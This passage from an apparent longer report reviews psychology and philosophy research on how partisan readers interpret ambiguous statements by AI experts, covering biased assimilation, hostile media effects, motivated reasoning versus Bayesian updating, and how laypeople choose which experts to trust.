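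Real politicians may benefit less from ambiguity. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None*, Simas ran an experiment based on Senator Kamala Harris's unclear position on healthcare in the 2020 presidential race. She found that ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two of her main Democratic rivals, and hurt her with some respondents against one of them, Elizabeth Warren. But Simas measured support, and a voter can assume that a vague candidate agrees with them and still dislike the vagueness. Similarly, sceptics could claim an expert as an ally but respect the expert less for sounding evasive.

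### Weighing a verdict that points both ways

A reader can fully understand both halves of a mixed verdict like Karpathy's and still find one half more convincing. The classic experiment on this is in Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). The appendix to Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash* (2020) describes that experiment's design and results in detail.

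Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so neither method could explain the students' preferences.

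On a scale from −8 to 8 for how well each study was carried out, supporters of the death penalty gave the favourable study 1.5 and the unfavourable one −1.6. Opponents rated both negatively, but gave a lower score to the favourable study, which they disagreed with (−2.1, against −0.3 for the unfavourable one).

In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), people spent longer examining arguments that contradicted their beliefs, raised more objections to them and so judged them weaker. If readers treat expert statements this way, a sceptic who reads Karpathy's "It's slop" has little reason to check what he said next, while an enthusiast will look for the context.

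The Stanford students also reported that reading both studies had made their views more extreme. Supporters of the death penalty said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against. The claim that mixed evidence drives people apart became the famous result, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the finding about ratings. Lord and colleagues relied on the students' own reports of how far they had moved. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's attitudes before and after has found polarisation. In four studies by Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), people rated essays in line with their own views, and the polarisation appeared in their own reports of how their attitudes had changed. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao concluded that polarisation after mixed evidence is real but infrequent.

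The original experiment had no control group, since all 48 students read the same mixture of evidence. Guess and Coppock repeated it online with 118 people and got very similar results, including the self-reported polarisation. But those 118 were part of a larger experiment in which other people read evidence for only one side or none. People of all starting views tended to move in the direction of the evidence they read. Among those with moderate views, each report that the death penalty worked raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each report that it didn't work lowered that belief by about the same amount.

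A balanced interview will probably leave sceptics and enthusiasts disagreeing about which half was sound, but there is little reason to expect it to push their opinions about AI further apart.

### Seeing an opponent instead

In 1980 *Time* magazine published a profile of Ronald Reagan, then running for president, and two readers wrote to complain. One called it a "slick hatchet job". The other thought it glossed over Reagan's flaws and asked, "Why didn't you just editorially endorse him?" Each reader thought the article favored the side they opposed.

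The letters appear in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, a 1985 paper by Vallone, Ross and Lepper. Ross and Lepper had run the death penalty experiment, and they were puzzled that partisans who found support in mixed evidence so often found hostility in the news. The three researchers tested this with coverage of the September 1982 massacre in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps in Beirut. Christian militiamen had killed civilians there after the Israeli army moved into West Beirut, and people disagreed bitterly about how much responsibility Israel bore.

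The researchers showed 36 minutes of American network news to 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. On a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), the pro-Israeli students rated the coverage 2.9 and the pro-Arab students rated it 6.7. Pro-Arab students thought that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable, compared with 16% for pro-Israeli students. Each group also believed that the programmes' editors personally held views opposed to its own. This resembles reading a statement as an endorsement, except that the students placed the source on the other side.

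Vallone and colleagues proposed two explanations and found support for both. One is that the groups seemed to have seen or remembered different programmes, as their estimates of the favourable references suggest. The other is that people convinced the truth is almost entirely on their side see a report that gives each side equal weight as badly slanted, even when they agree with others about what it contained. The two groups still disagreed about bias after the researchers statistically adjusted for what each thought the programmes contained, so their different memories don't fully explain the disagreement.

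People on opposing sides could easily take the same statement by an AI researcher as slanted against them, even if they hear every word correctly. Someone who is certain that superintelligence will kill everyone may see "a serious risk that deserves more study" as an attempt to play down the danger, while someone who thinks the whole subject is science fiction may take it for propaganda.

In both groups, students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their side. But knowledge and emotional involvement went together so closely that the researchers couldn't cleanly separate their effects.

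The researchers had no independent measure of how balanced the coverage was, so one group may have been partly right. The pro-Arab group was small, and the researchers deliberately recruited members of student associations on both sides. Later researchers found hostile media effects on many other topics, but strong feelings seem to matter. Before the Beirut study, Vallone and colleagues had asked supporters of Reagan and Jimmy Carter to rate articles about the 1980 election after it was over. They found no general tendency to see hostile bias, and few participants still felt strongly about either candidate.

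### When readers see an ally and when they see an opponent

What readers think of the speaker makes a large difference. The clearest result in the candidate survey is that people overestimate how much they agree with a vague speaker whom they consider one of their own. They should also overestimate how much they disagree with a speaker they dislike, but the evidence for this is patchier. Respondents saw candidates from the other party as only slightly further from their own position, and the strong effect in the Beirut study came from people who cared intensely about the subject, so dislike alone may not be enough.

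It is harder to predict how readers will interpret a speaker with no clear allegiance. People made no systematic error about unlabelled candidates, whose words could have suited anyone. Colbert's allegiance wasn't obvious when he was in character, but his words were conservative if taken literally, and conservatives were the ones who took them literally. So readers may be likely to count a neutral expert as an ally when the plain wording sounds friendly to their side, and to guess without much bias when it favours neither side. That would explain why the sceptic and the worried reader can both count the invented researcher as an ally, since the sentence about safe superintelligence sounds friendly to each of them.

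This also complicates Sherif's finding that strongly committed people push moderate statements away. The most conservative students were the most inclined to count Colbert as a conservative. Commitment may make readers stricter about a statement that falls short of their position and readier to accept one that appears to match it. If so, a partisan community would claim more experts as allies, and denounce more, than the general public does, depending on how each remark is worded.

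The speaker's role probably matters too. Vallone and colleagues expected their result to extend to others who stand between two sides, such as referees and marriage counsellors, because each side expects them to see that it is right. People treat AI experts sometimes as allies and sometimes as referees. When a researcher appears on a podcast, one friendly sentence may be enough for a camp to count her as an ally, but if she writes an official assessment of the same evidence, the camp may notice every concession to the other side. Nobody has tested this directly.

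Marcus's reading of Sutskever and the rival executives' reading of Amodei fit the pattern reasonably well, but it's easy to find a pattern in two cases after the fact.

### The missing experiment on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested any of this with experts' statements about AI, and the results from other subjects may not carry over. Tomz and Van Houweling's party labels worked because Americans know roughly what Democrats and Republicans want, whereas the camps in the AI debate are newer and many people couldn't name one. Most of the public may feel about AI as the 1980 voters felt about an election that was over, while members of partisan communities may feel more like the students who watched the news from Beirut.

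Researchers could find out with a fairly cheap survey. They would first ask people how soon AI will match humans at most work, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and whether governments should slow it down. A single scale from "for AI" to "against AI" would hide the points on which opposed camps agree. A week or two later, the same people would read short ambiguous statements and mark where they thought the speaker stood on each question.

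To measure a shift, researchers need to know the right answer. Tomz and Van Houweling had to assume that it was the middle of the bracket. With real experts, researchers could ask the speakers to fill in the same questionnaire. They should also let readers mark several positions at once, or say that they can't tell. In a 2008 survey of 983 Americans, Tomz and Van Houweling let people do this for John McCain and Barack Obama, and about half of those who placed each candidate used more than one position. People can evidently report that a statement is ambiguous when a survey lets them.

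The researchers would then randomly vary what readers are told about the speaker. Some would learn nothing about her, others that she had signed a call to pause AI development, and others that she had called AI a bubble. Since these descriptions are fair evidence of her views, people with no stake in the debate should read them too. Their guesses would show how much each description reasonably implies, and any shift beyond that among members of a camp would be bending. Another group would read a plain version of each statement, a comparison the Colbert study lacked.

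Judging from the spread of answers in the candidate survey, researchers would need about 450 people in a group to reliably detect a contrast effect as small as 0.11, roughly three times as many as Tomz and Van Houweling had. A representative sample of adults would contain few members of AI communities, so researchers would have to recruit them through forums, newsletters and campaign groups and report their results separately.

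## Is this motivated reasoning or ordinary inference?

Even a good survey of how camps read AI experts would not show why they read them that way. A sceptic who counts an ambiguous researcher as an ally may be reasoning toward the answer he wants. He may also be interpreting an unclear remark using what he already believes, as any sensible person would. The difference matters to an expert who wants people to understand her, because a remedy for one may do little for the other.

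Ordinary inference can look like confirmation bias. In Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020), the blogger believes a friend in Berkeley who says a coyote walked past her house, but would assume she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating if she reported a polar bear. The friend is equally reliable in both cases, yet the blogger accepts only the report that fits existing beliefs. This is reasonable because coyotes live in the hills outside Berkeley and polar bears don't.

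### How a fair reader updates

Suppose a researcher who is either a sceptic or worried about catastrophe makes an ambiguous remark. Before hearing it, one community thought there was a 70% chance that she was a sceptic, and another thought 30%. A sceptic would make the remark with probability 0.5, and a worried researcher with probability 0.4. Under Bayes' rule, both communities should multiply their odds that she is a sceptic by 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25.

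| | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| Belief beforehand that she is a sceptic | 70% | 30% |
| The same belief as odds | 2.33 | 0.43 |
| Odds after the remark (× 1.25) | 2.92 | 0.54 |
| Belief afterwards | about 75% | about 35% |

Both communities moved five points in the same direction, as the evidence warranted. The first still thinks she is probably a sceptic and the second still thinks she probably isn't, because the remark was too weak to settle the question, not because either community was biased.

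If she kept making remarks of this kind, fair readers would eventually agree. Four independent remarks would bring the second community to 51%, but a community that sees the same clip forty times should update only once.

### Remembering an ambiguous remark as a clear one

People rarely remember all the things a remark might have meant. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) models this mathematically. When a reader in the model sees an ambiguous signal, he decides which meaning is likelier given his current beliefs, then remembers that meaning and forgets that the signal was ambiguous.

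Readers who have to react to an ambiguous remark on the spot should choose the more likely meaning, given what they already believe. They make a mistake if they then treat that guess as new evidence for the belief that produced it. Fryer and his co-authors call this "double updating".

Suppose a plainly sceptical remark is four times as likely to come from a sceptic as from a worried researcher, and a plain warning is four times as likely to come from a worried researcher. The first community remembers the ambiguous remark as plain scepticism, so its odds that the researcher is a sceptic rise from 2.33 to 9.33, or from 70% to about 90%. The second remembers it as a plain warning, so its odds fall from 0.43 to 0.11, or from 30% to about 10%. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 80 because they started with different beliefs and forgot that the remark was ambiguous, even though neither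 wanted the researcher to be on its side.

These errors add up over time. In an example from the paper, two people start out 75% and 25% confident in some claim, and each clear signal doubles or halves their odds. They see three clear signals for the claim, two against it and five ambiguous ones. If they ignored the ambiguous signals, they would end at 86% and 40%. In the model, they instead store every ambiguous signal as support for what they already think, and end at more than 99% and about 2%.

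Fryer and colleagues proved that more evidence may never bring together people who interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe. If a clear signal is right with probability p, two people who start on opposite sides can become permanently certain of opposite conclusions once the ambiguous share of signals exceeds (p − ½) ÷ p. When clear signals are right two-thirds of the time, that threshold is a quarter. Nobody has counted what share of experts' remarks about AI are ambiguous, but a quarter doesn't seem high.

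In the model, early signals also have more influence because they determine how people read later ones. Order makes no difference under Bayes' rule, so checking whether it matters helps tell the explanations apart.

To test the model, the researchers recruited 608 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants rated on a scale from −8 to 8 whether the death penalty deters murder and whether human activity is causing global warming. They then read six summaries of real research on each topic, some supporting the claim, some opposing it and some unclear. They rated what each summary showed, then gave their own opinions again.

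People interpreted the summaries in the direction of their prior beliefs, but only slightly. On the unclear climate summary, participants at opposite ends of the 16-point scale would differ by about 1.3 points. As the researchers acknowledge, Bayes' rule would also lead us to expect this, so the result supports only the half of the model in which people reason sensibly.

The evidence for double counting is weaker. After people read the summaries, their opinions on climate change spread out, but their opinions on the death penalty didn't spread significantly. The paper's more striking result is that over half the participants moved further from the average opinion on at least one topic. Only a third did so on each topic, however. If a third of people moved outward by chance on each of two unrelated topics, about 55% would do so at least once, and the figure in the experiment was 55.1%. Everyone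 read the summaries, so there is no comparison group to show how much people's answers would have changed without them.

The researchers also concede that no experiment can completely rule out Bayesian updating, since participants may hold beliefs that nobody asked about. Suppose one reader thinks AI companies pressure their researchers to sound upbeat, and another thinks researchers exaggerate dangers to win funding. The first will treat mild concern as a serious alarm, and the second will discount it. Both can be following Bayes' rule even if the same remark moves them in opposite directions.

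### Why motives are hard to detect

Motivated reasoning adds a wish to the calculation. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, models a motivated person as someone who acts on an extra signal in favour of the answer he would like. In terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × strength of the evidence × pull of the preferred answer

For a fair reader the pull is 1, and the formula is Bayes' rule. If each of the two communities wants the researcher as an ally, a pull of 3.2 toward "sceptic" in the first and a pull of 5 the other way in the second would move their beliefs to 90% and 10%, the same as those of the forgetful readers. Someone who knew only the beliefs before and after could not tell whether the readers had been motivated or forgetful.

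Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that most experiments on political bias have trouble separating motivated reasoning from ordinary inference. They criticise two standard designs. In "Outcome Switching", researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its conclusion suits the participant's politics. In "Party Cues", they attribute the same information to a friendly or an unfriendly source. Researchers assign these versions at random, but that alone does not show that motivation caused any difference in responses.

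Tappin and his co-authors object that random assignment changes more than participants' motivation, because participants usually also think the conclusions they dislike are false. In the death penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, for example, a supporter who rated the unfavourable study poorly may have wanted it to be wrong, or may have reasoned that a study with a surprising result is more likely to contain a mistake. Party labels likewise stir up loyalty and also give people information. Attributing a sentence about superintelligence to a known pessimist instead of a known sceptic would change both how readers felt about the speaker and what the sentence probably meant.

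Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, found the same difficulty throughout research on climate opinion. In one experiment they discuss, a message about scientific consensus moved every group except knowledgeable Republicans. They may have been protecting a belief, or they may have had little confidence in climate scientists. Druckman and McGrath think motivated reasoning could still be common but hard to identify. They also point out that people who want the truth can get it wrong, for example when they become surer of climate change on an unusually warm day.

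One good reply from defenders of the motivated reasoning explanation is that researchers can measure beliefs and wishes separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of an invented study, some of them without knowing its result. Both beliefs and wishes affected their judgments. This doesn't fully separate the two, because supporting a policy and believing it works can each lead to the other.

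The other reply is that a person's starting beliefs may already be biased. Bayes' rule gives the right way to update from 70% to 75%, but it doesn't ensure that 70% was reasonable. If members of the first community reached 70% by following only people who call AI a bubble, their 75% is unreliable too, however carefully they updated. Hutmacher and colleagues add that, either way, society has a problem if people with different views can't agree on what the same evidence shows.

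Tappin and colleagues argue against treating every partisan disagreement as proof of motivated reasoning, though they don't claim that motives have no effect. Later writers have largely accepted this argument. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) cites their paper among others in concluding that earlier research doesn't justify calling partisan motivated reasoning pervasive or inevitable.

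### Are clever readers more biased?

One famous result suggested that skill with numbers makes political bias worse. Many people who argue about AI online are good with numbers, so they would be especially prone to twisting evidence if this were true. Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017) gave people a table of results and asked what it showed. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, used a similar puzzle about a skin cream:

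| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 25 | 7 |
| Did not use the cream | 32 | 18 |

The rash improved for 78% of those who used the cream (25 out of 32) and 64% of those who didn't (32 out of 50). A hurried reader may conclude that the cream doesn't work because 32 is more than 25.

In the 2017 study, numerate people interpreted a table about skin cream more accurately than others did. When the table was about whether banning concealed handguns affected crime, numerate participants' answers followed their politics more closely than other people's did. Kahan and his co-authors called this motivated numeracy. They argued that people accept a first impression that suits them and do the arithmetic only when it doesn't.

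Kahan's team later reported similar results from another large sample, but other researchers have mostly replicated only half the finding. Baker and colleagues tested 1,202 people on several political topics. Participants were more often right when the correct answer suited their politics, but numeracy didn't widen the gap. Numerate people were more accurate whether or not they liked the answer. Lind and colleagues (2022) tested about 1,000 people and found 69% accuracy when the right answer suited their beliefs and 51% when it didn't. Again, numerate people showed no extra bias. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) review these attempts in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* and point to one possible exception, a 2022 study by Strömbäck and colleagues.

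Baker's test was easier to pass than the original by Kahan's team. Kahan's team designed their tables so that the obvious shortcuts always gave the wrong answer. Through an oversight, one shortcut in Baker's tables always gave the right answer, so participants had less need for arithmetic.

In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) compared the conclusions people drew from political information with those an unbiased Bayesian would draw. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz that rewards reconsidering one's first answer, came closer to the Bayesian conclusions. So there is little reason to fear that the technically skilled members of AI communities are worse readers than everyone else, though they may still favour their own side, as Baker's numerate participants did.

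The cause of the remaining gap is unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest that some people may answer the question "What is true?" when the researchers meant "What does this table show?" Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that people fall back on their beliefs when the sums are hard. They gave British participants a table on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. That fits their suspicion, but it doesn't rule out motivation, because motivated people also need room for interpretation and the percentages removed most of it.

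### A test with a message that contains no information

Thaler designed an experiment to isolate the effect of what people want to believe. He asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers on subjects such as crime and racial discrimination. For each question, participants gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the correct answer was higher, or lower, than their number. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which, and had to estimate the chance that it was True News.

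The participant had already judged the answer equally likely to be above or below the number, so "higher" was exactly as likely to come from one source as from the other. A fair reader should therefore ignore the message, whatever their politics. Prior beliefs don't help settle the ambiguity either, because they are evenly split at that number. A reader who finds "higher" more believable than "lower" is probably responding to what they would like to be true.

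Participants rated messages that favoured their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that favoured the other party. Their trust in messages on neutral topics fell in between. The gap was wider among stronger partisans. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same result. He also checked whether people had misreported their even-bet numbers or misunderstood the sources, and found that both were unlikely to explain the gap.

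This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, but the effect is modest. A gap of 9 points corresponds to a pull of about 1.2 in each direction, much weaker than the 3.2 and 5 in the invented example. With a pull of 1.2, the two communities would finish at about 78% and 31%, compared with 75% and 35% for fair readers. Members of a committed AI community might feel a stronger pull than the average American does about crime statistics.

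Researchers could adapt the test to AI experts by asking sceptics and enthusiasts to guess how many years a named researcher expects to pass before AI matches people at most work. Participants would choose a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, then see a message claiming that her forecast is longer or shorter than their guess. Their guess already reflects everything they know about her, so if sceptics were quicker to believe "longer" and enthusiasts "shorter", that would show that they want her on their side.

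A weakness of Thaler's test is that nobody receives such messages in real life. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, designed a more natural test based on order. A fair reader of two pieces of information should reach the same conclusion whichever came first. If the first piece makes people want a certain answer, they may read the second one differently.

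In their first study, 1,500 Americans considered real ballot measures that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present a measure as backed by either side. People were about 12 points more willing to vote for a measure when politicians from their own party backed it. But the endorsement had no more influence on people who saw it before reading a reason for or against the measure than on people who saw it afterwards, so they seem to have treated it as information. Measures like these arouse little partisan feeling, so the result may not carry over to more bitter disputes.

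In the second study, another 1,500 people were randomly assigned to write an argument for or against a measure. Among those who learned their side after reading the information, people who argued in favour ended up 7 points more supportive than people who argued against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12 points. An assigned side is not evidence about whether a measure is good, so neither Bayes' rule nor a poor memory for ambiguity readily explains why the gap was larger when people knew their side early. Participants could also earn a bonus for persuasive writing, which gave them a practical reason to concentrate on the points they could use.

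Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may distort people's thinking more than party loyalty does. If so, the people most likely to misread an AI expert are those who read her in order to post about her. Fryer and colleagues predict, for a different reason, that people who must repeatedly commit to an interpretation will polarise faster than people who seldom have to. A member of a partisan community who comments on every new interview is both reading in order to post and repeatedly committing to an interpretation.

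### What each explanation implies for experts

An expert talking to fair readers needs to say something that distinguishes her view from the alternatives. Suppose the researcher in the example is worried about catastrophe, and after her ambiguous remark she adds a sentence that a worried researcher is ten times as likely to say as a sceptic. The first community began 70% sure that she was a sceptic. If the ambiguous remark did not change that estimate, and the community reads the new sentence fairly, it should now be about 81% sure that she is worried.

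| Type of reader | After the ambiguous remark | After the clear sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 75% | 23% |
| Fair, but with a pull of 1.2 toward "sceptic" | 78% | 30% |
| Stores the ambiguous remark as clear | 90% | 48% |

The clear sentence changes the minds of fair readers and mildly motivated ones. Readers who have already taken the remark as plain scepticism end up undecided, because the clear sentence first has to cancel out evidence that the remark never really gave them. For their sake, the expert should add the clear sentence right after the ambiguous one, before they settle on a meaning.

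This assumes that readers think she is sincere. If they suspect that she added the sentence to please her employer, even fair readers will treat it as weak evidence, and repeating it won't help much. Druckman and McGrath advise meeting such an audience's standards of credibility, which may mean letting someone it already trusts make the point.

An expert addressing strongly motivated readers has to make the conclusion easier to accept. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of a conservative who might support climate policy more readily if it is presented as protecting God's creation than as a criticism of capitalism. They also cite experiments in which rewards for accuracy reduced bias.

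*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* describes two large experiments in which people relied less on party cues when they had information about the policy itself. Thinking harder did not have this effect on its own. An expert will therefore probably do more good by adding a missing fact than by telling her audience to read carefully.

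## How do laypeople decide which experts to trust?

Before readers interpret an AI expert's words, they have to decide that she is worth listening to. Few of them can check her work, so they rely on credibility cues such as her credentials, her past predictions, who pays her and whether she shares their values. Philosophers have debated which cues people should use. Psychologists studying the cues people actually use have found that it matters a great deal whether the expert agrees with them.

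### Comparing two forecasters

The philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how people with no confident opinion of their own could reasonably trust one expert over another. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, third parties' appraisals (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Suppose you know nothing about machine learning and have to choose between two AI forecasters. One expects AI to match people at most office work by 2030, and the other doesn't expect that before 2050.

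You could begin with the experts' arguments, though many will rest on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only specialists can check. If the 2030 forecaster says that a new training method works well, you can't tell whether that's true or how much it would prove. But you can still follow the debate, and if she answers every objection the 2050 forecaster raises and he never answers hers, Goldman thinks you have a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign that she knows more. Goldman is warier of a quick and confident delivery, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have that too. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can tell the difference. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well.

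You could also count how many other forecasters agree with each of them. Goldman shows that a second opinion adds something only if this ratio is above 1:

strength of the second opinion = chance that she agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance that she agrees if it is false

A second expert's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if, once the first expert has made it, the second is more likely to agree when it's true than when it's false. Suppose one forecaster is twice as likely to predict 2030 if that date is right as if it's wrong. If a second, equally good forecaster working independently also predicts 2030, the evidence for that date doubles from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1, and with five such forecasters in total it reaches 32 to 1. But if the second simply repeats 80% of what the first believes, true or false, the agreement adds nothing and the evidence stays at 2 to 1. Goldman's example of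 this kind of repetition is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes.

AI forecasters read one another's posts and often extend the same trend lines, such as the one in METR's chart of time horizons, though they don't simply copy one another. If forty forecasters extend the same line, their agreement may be little stronger evidence than a single forecast. Levy points out that relying on others can be appropriate, as when a biologist relies on evolutionary theory without having tested it herself. Laypeople would need to know the field well to tell healthy reliance from herding.

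Goldman sees credentials as a similar kind of evidence, because a university awards degrees to people who have mastered what its examiners consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that a forecaster can train a model, but much weaker evidence that they know when companies will replace accountants with AI. The best-known experts also disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and LeCun has long dismissed the catastrophe that the other two warn about.

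If the 2030 forecaster owns shares in an AI company and the 2050 forecaster doesn't, Goldman would let you favour the 2050 forecaster, provided you had no other evidence. He cites a comparison of published analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded analyses reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. But the 2050 forecaster may also have a financial interest, such as selling a newsletter to people who enjoy hearing that AI is overrated. Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field, such as a habit of exaggerating results to win funding. The novice can't detect it by asking other experts in the field, because they share it.

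Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. People who keep getting such questions right must know something the rest of us don't.

Laypeople can't yet check forecasts about 2030, but they can check what the same forecasters predicted for earlier years. This is harder when the predictions were vague. If a forecaster wrote in 2024 that AI would "do most programming" by 2026, readers need to know whether she meant lines of code or finished products, and her critics will choose the version that makes her wrong. Levy argues that if track records could settle the disputes that persist, people would already have used them. That seems too pessimistic for forecasts, since a dispute can persist because the date hasn't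 arrived. Forecasters who publish precise, dated predictions give novices a track record they can use.

### Can laypeople do this well enough?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argued in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge whom to believe on a scientific question. They need to assess a speaker's expertise, honesty and willingness to answer other experts' objections, and then find out whether the trustworthy experts agree.

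She ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople at the bottom, through scientists in other fields, to the leaders of the field in question. She illustrates willingness to answer objections with a dispute over evolution. A denier says there are no fossils of animals in transition between species, a palaeontologist describes a series leading from four-legged land animals to whales, and the denier repeats his claim. A layperson who knows nothing about whales can still see that he hasn't replied to the palaeontologist.

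Anderson tested her method on climate change by searching Google and following the links from the first permanent result, a Wikipedia article. She soon found a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. She also found a petition against that view with about 31,000 signatures. Only 1,400 signatories claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject, and when *Scientific American* looked into 30 of those, it found one active researcher.

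This method gives a clear answer on climate change because the experts largely agree. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until a consensus forms, so someone following her method would not side with either a forecaster who expects AI to match office workers by 2030 or one who expects it by 2050. Few members of a partisan community would accept that advice.

Anderson's standard of honesty is unusually demanding, since she expects experts to avoid misleading people by stating beliefs "liable to be misinterpreted without further explanation". An expert who stays silent after seeing a camp adopt her ambiguous remark would fall short of it. Karpathy and Sutskever both posted explanations within days, which is roughly what Anderson asks.

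Levy's main objection is that both sides of a dispute already use criteria like these. Each side respects credentials from the institutions it trusts. Climate contrarians accuse mainstream scientists of groupthink and of chasing grants, which are failings that Goldman tells novices to look for. Levy concludes that people can use the criteria to extend their existing trust to new people, but not to find out whether they already trust the right people. He compares a novice who judges between experts to a scientist who makes claims about someone else's field, and asks why the novice would do better if the scientist is unreliable there.

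Anderson counts taking quotations out of context as a sign of dishonesty. In disputes about AI, people on both sides could apply this test sincerely and find each other untrustworthy. A sceptic who thinks Sutskever predicted the end of progress will see people who stress his optimism as quoting selectively, and they will think the same of the sceptic.

Anderson's petition example still holds despite Levy's objection. A person can see that one active researcher in a sample of 30 is very few without understanding the climate. But they do need to trust *Scientific American* and Wikipedia, and someone who regards both as captured can't make this judgment. Anderson's method seems good at exposing crude imitations of expertise but much less useful for choosing between two serious researchers who disagree.

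Anderson also distinguishes the ability to judge experts from the inclination to do so. Between 2007 and 2010, as climate scientists grew more confident, the share of Americans who thought human activity had caused global warming fell from 61% to 50%. She blames misleading news reports, a shortage of conversation between people who disagree, and "cultural cognition", the tendency to judge factual claims by whether they fit one's idea of a good society.

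### Judging the scientist by the conclusion

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his collaborators developed the theory of cultural cognition. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested it with fictional scientists. They gave each scientist a photograph, a distinguished academic record and a quotation about climate change, nuclear waste disposal or laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Some participants read that the risk was high, while others read a quotation from the same scientist saying it was low. Participants then said whether the scientist was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

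The researchers measured participants' worldviews on two scales. The hierarchical-egalitarian scale measures how far a person thinks society should be organised by rank. The individualist-communitarian scale measures whether a person thinks people should mostly look after themselves or the community should look after everyone. Hierarchical individualists tend to dislike claims of environmental danger because the remedy is usually regulation. Egalitarian communitarians tend to welcome such claims because they are already suspicious of powerful businesses.

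Anderson reports how many in each group accepted the climate scientist as an expert:

| Participants | Scientist says the risk is high | Scientist says the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarians | 89% | 51% |
| Hierarchical individualists | 23% | 86% |

Kahan and colleagues found that people's trust in a climate scientist depended on whether his conclusion fit their worldview. They kept his credentials the same and varied only whether he described the risk of climate change as high or low. This changed the share of people who considered him a trustworthy expert by 38 percentage points among those with egalitarian, communitarian views, and by 63 points among those with hierarchical, individualistic views. The researchers concluded that worldviews also shaped people's beliefs about expert opinion on nuclear waste and handguns.

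Judgments like these could give people very different pictures of what scientists think. If a field had 100 scientists who said the risk was high and 100 who said it was low, and each group accepted them as experts at the rates in the table, egalitarian communitarians would recognise 140 experts, 64% of whom say the risk is high. Hierarchical individualists would recognise 109, 21% of whom say so. In the survey itself, hierarchical individualists were 57% less likely than egalitarian communitarians to perceive a scientific consensus that temperatures are rising. Both groups were willing to defer to scientists, but they disagreed about what most scientists believed.

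It can be reasonable to think less of an expert who reaches a conclusion you find improbable, just as it was reasonable to doubt the friend who reported a polar bear in Berkeley. Suppose a scientist's record makes you 80% sure that she is a real expert. Suppose also that experts answer such questions correctly 90% of the time and that impostors guess. If you are 90% sure that the risk is high and she says it's low, Bayes' rule lowers your confidence that she is an expert to 59%. If she says it's high, your confidence rises to 87%. So a fair reader's ratings would also depend on the scientist's conclusion, although less than the hierarchical individualists' ratings did.

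A fair reader would also become less confident that the risk is high. In this example, her confidence should fall from 90% to 66% when the scientist says the risk is low. People make a mistake if they trust the expert less but don't change their own view at all. The ratings in this study can't show how many participants did that.

Kahan and colleagues' theory also predicts that telling people about a scientific consensus will divide them further. Van der Linden, whose work Kahan had criticized, argues in his reply, *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (2017), that this prediction has largely failed.

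Kahan's fictional scientists took clear positions. When an AI researcher's statement is ambiguous, readers have to interpret it first, and their interpretation could affect how expert she seems. A sceptic who reads the invented researcher's sentence about safe superintelligence as a sign that AI progress is stagnating may then notice her publications, but if he reads it as a prediction of doom, he might notice that she has never run a business.

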